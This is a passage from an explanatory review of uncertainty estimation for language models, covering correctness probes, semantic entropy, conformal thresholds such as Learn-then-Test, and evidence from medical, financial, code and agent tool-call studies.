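| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

AUROC doesn't show how well an estimator works when only a low error rate is acceptable. For Ministral on BioASQ, none of the three entropy-based scores could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the program refused nearly every question. Confident errors limit how far refusals can reduce the error rate. When Phillips and colleagues tuned a threshold to a strict target, the error rate on the test answers stayed well above that target. Adding the correctness probe reduced the lowest achievable error rate and brought the error rates closer to their targets.

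Averaged over the four models, adding the probe changed the target calibration error as follows:

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.28 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.08 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.18 | 0.55 → 0.50 |

The probe helped most when added to the weakest score. Adding it to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, although Phillips and colleagues describe the improvement in AUROC as consistent. For Ministral on MedicalQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628.

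A well-fitted combination shouldn't do so much worse than one of its inputs. The likely cause is that the researchers trained the combination on the same 700 answers as the correctness probe. A probe does better on its training answers than on new ones, so the combination probably gave it too much weight. The researchers acknowledge the overlap and expect its effect to be mild. Training the combination on answers not used to train the probe would avoid the problem.

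MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, is the exception that Phillips and colleagues discuss. The models got only 17% to 23% of its questions right, so each probe had roughly 120 to 160 correct answers to learn from. The measure may also explain part of the bad result. If a program answers nothing, Phillips and colleagues assign it the model's error rate without abstention. Gemma got 83% of its MedicalQA answers wrong, so a program that always abstained would have a target calibration error of about 0.65. Six of the seven methods have a value of 0.657 for Gemma, so they probably refused every question, which would make the program useless but wouldn't put anyone at risk.

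The error limits in this study are also loose for medicine. Phillips and colleagues call an error rate of up to 15% a "high-trust" regime, and their strictest target is 5%. They could not have confirmed a much stricter target with 150 test answers, because even 150 correct answers would support only an error rate below 2%.

### Evidence from medicine

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in summaries of reports on operations that remove blood clots after a stroke. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the affected blood vessel was on. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, warn that a wrong dosage or drug interaction can be life-threatening, and that patients often can't check what a model tells them.

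Doctors don't always catch such errors either. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. All the physicians had been given some training in using AI.

Learned estimators can find some medical errors, but they are sensitive to how a question is written. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes for four language models on questions in textbook style. AUROC was 0.095 lower on average in three other styles, and fell most for text written like clinical notes. This is discouraging for hospitals, whose records look more like notes than textbooks.

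Wang and colleagues studied a medical system that draws eight answers from a language model and, if they disagree, retrieves documents and tries again. With Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed on the first try for 746 of MedQA's exam questions, but the agreed answer was wrong for 100 of these (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

To find these errors, the researchers had the model search for evidence against its own answer, then answer eight more times with that evidence. Across three datasets, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3% to 6% of those where it had been right. The retrieved evidence seems to have caused these changes, because telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

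This check needs no graded answers. Combined with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another, it had an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous MedQA answers. It took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to generate the answers. Most of the wrong answers still passed the challenge, so the check is useful as one input to an estimator but can't be the only safeguard.

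A model's stated confidence is a weak substitute for a learned estimator. In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, a model recommended which drugs patients could stop taking. Letting it abstain when unsure helped only slightly, because it never stated a confidence below 54%, even when it was wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that agreement and entropy across sampled answers also made o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models look far more reliable than they were.

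High accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared models on multiple-choice questions about patient records. Llama 3.1 70B was right 95.7% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.123, while Llama 3.3 70B was right 95.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.039. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration. A hospital therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its published accuracy, and only a minority of studies report calibration, according to *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the field.

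Good labels are also harder to get in medicine than in trivia. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six language models graded summaries of patient data for hallucinations. Their agreement with radiologists was low, between 0.37 and 0.55. The models missed some hallucinations and reported some that weren't there.

Researchers sometimes train on imperfect labels because they need so many. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) describes an estimator for single sentences in X-ray reports. Its labels come from a program that is right 80% of the time on its own test set. The researchers also balanced the training data to include about as many correct sentences as incorrect ones, so the estimator needs recalibrating for real reports.

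### Finance, code and tool calls

The best evidence that probes can find confident errors in a specialised field comes from finance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested them on FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. It counted an answer as confident if all the sampled answers agreed. Among these confident answers, a probe that read the hidden states before the model answered had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73, which was 0.07 to 0.16 higher than a trained combination of scores based on the model's output. Even at 0.73, the probe misranks about one in four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

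Code is better suited to training estimators than medicine or finance, because running a program's tests provides fairly objective labels. In a master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on programs written by open models. The probes had an AUROC of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic problems. They could transfer to other programming tasks, but much of the loss in performance remained for real software projects, where tests are often incomplete and a reliable estimator would be most useful. Klassert also trained probes to find the faulty line in programs already known to be wrong. In the best setting, the three highest-scoring lines included the fault 81% of the time.

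An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot, because it calls tools such as calculators or payment systems and acts on the results. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small neural network to predict from hidden states whether a call names the wrong tool or contains wrong values. A program could then block the call before it runs. The calls in their tests were mostly calculations about money, health or carbon emissions. The last column of the table applies the published error rates to the case in which only 2% of calls are wrong:

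| Model | Wrong calls | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls flagged | Share of flags that are right | The same, if 2% of calls are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 53% | 3% | 86% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 61% | 18% | 71% | 6% |
| Qwen 7B | 17% | 62% | 24% | 34% | 5% |

A probe that blocks 24% of correct calls would make an agent nearly unusable, and all three probes miss well over a third of the wrong calls. Even these results may be too favourable, because for two of the models the number of calls in the results equals the size of the whole dataset, including the 60% set aside for training.

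Healy and colleagues report that their method has higher recall than running the agent three times and checking whether the calls agree, but they average their method's recall over right and wrong calls and report the alternative's for wrong calls only. Checking for agreement caught 79% of wrong calls for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama and 45% for Qwen, with almost no false alarms. The comparison is rough because the agreement tests for Llama and Qwen seem to have had a smaller share of wrong calls. Still, if a wrong call could move money, running the agent three times looks like the better choice for two of these models.

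### How conformal methods set thresholds

A threshold that keeps errors within a limit on one batch of answers may do so partly by luck. Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that met the limit on 150 answers, and they don't claim a guarantee for new ones. Conformal methods are statistical procedures that choose a threshold cautiously enough to provide such a guarantee.

The simplest version gives the user a set of possible answers. Suppose a developer wants the set to include the right option of a multiple-choice question 90% of the time:

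1. Take 99 graded questions that played no part in training. For each, record one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort these 99 scores from lowest to highest. The 90th is the cut-off.
3. For a new question, compute the same score for every option and keep those at or below the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right option. This holds for any language model, although a bad one will produce large sets. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any of the old ones would not change the probabilities. Random draws from one unchanging source satisfy it.

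The size of the set can be used to measure doubt. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that, on medical questions, larger sets went with lower accuracy and more abstention. But if a program answers only when the set contains a single option, there is no guarantee about those answers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 questions get a single option, which is right 400 times, and that the other 500 sets contain every option. The sets include the right option for 900 questions, which meets a 90% guarantee, but 100 of the program's 500 answers, or 20%, are wrong.

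A method called Learn-then-Test can limit the error rate among accepted answers directly. For each possible threshold, it counts the accepted answers *n* and the errors *E* among them in a graded batch, then computes the chance of so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit *α*:

*p* = P(Binomial(*n*, *α*) ≤ *E*).

A threshold passes if *p* is small enough. With no errors, *p* is (1 − *α*)ⁿ, which is how the figure of 300 answers was calculated. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so each has to meet a stricter standard. With ten thresholds and 95% confidence overall, *p* has to be at most 0.005 for each, which raises the number of correct answers needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 528.

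Wang and colleagues applied this method to the unanimous answers on MedQA. With an error limit of 15%, the program could answer 55% of these questions, and 9.0% of its answers were wrong. With more graded answers, it could answer 89%. With a limit of 10%, it could answer only 22%, even with the additional graded answers. The guarantee at 15% is weak, because only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong.

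### When an average guarantee fails

The basic guarantees cover the average over all questions, so a program can meet its error limit and still be unreliable on some kinds of question. Suppose a program must keep errors below 5%. If it gets 4% wrong on common diseases, which make up 98% of the questions, and 50% wrong on rare ones, its overall error rate is 4.9%.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the average guarantee does not constrain how errors are spread over individual cases. Ideally the guarantee would hold for every possible input, but a practical compromise is for it to hold for each of several groups. Each group then needs its own graded answers. If rare diseases make up 2% of the questions, a developer who grades answers at random has to grade about 15,000 to get 300 about rare diseases. Choosing the questions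 by disease would avoid most of this grading, but only for diseases the developer thought to include.

Pooling groups can also leave a developer without a usable threshold. When Wang and colleagues applied Learn-then-Test to all the MedQA questions at once, no threshold passed at any error limit they tried, up to 20%. A simpler method returned a threshold for a 10% limit, but 15.7% of the accepted answers were wrong. Unanimous and disputed answers have very different error rates, so they had to set a separate threshold for each. They also had to keep MedQA separate from a second set of medical questions, because no threshold passed for the two together.

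If the mix of questions changes after calibration, even the average guarantee can fail. This happened in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), where Salem and colleagues tried to catch a fixed share of hallucinations while the mix varied. A standard conformal method came close to the target on average, but its results varied more across mixes than those of a method that adapts to the type of question.

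The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the settings used to run the model change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models with a target of 90%. The sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the settings were the same during calibration and testing, but the guarantee no longer held when the settings differed. A developer who changes these settings therefore needs to calibrate again.

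Wang and colleagues advise hospitals to calibrate on their own cases and to recalibrate when the cases change. Hospitals also need to grade answers to notice the change. A hospital that grades ten randomly chosen accepted answers a day needs a month to collect 300. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the daily sample will contain an error only about once every four days, so the rise could easily go unnoticed for weeks.
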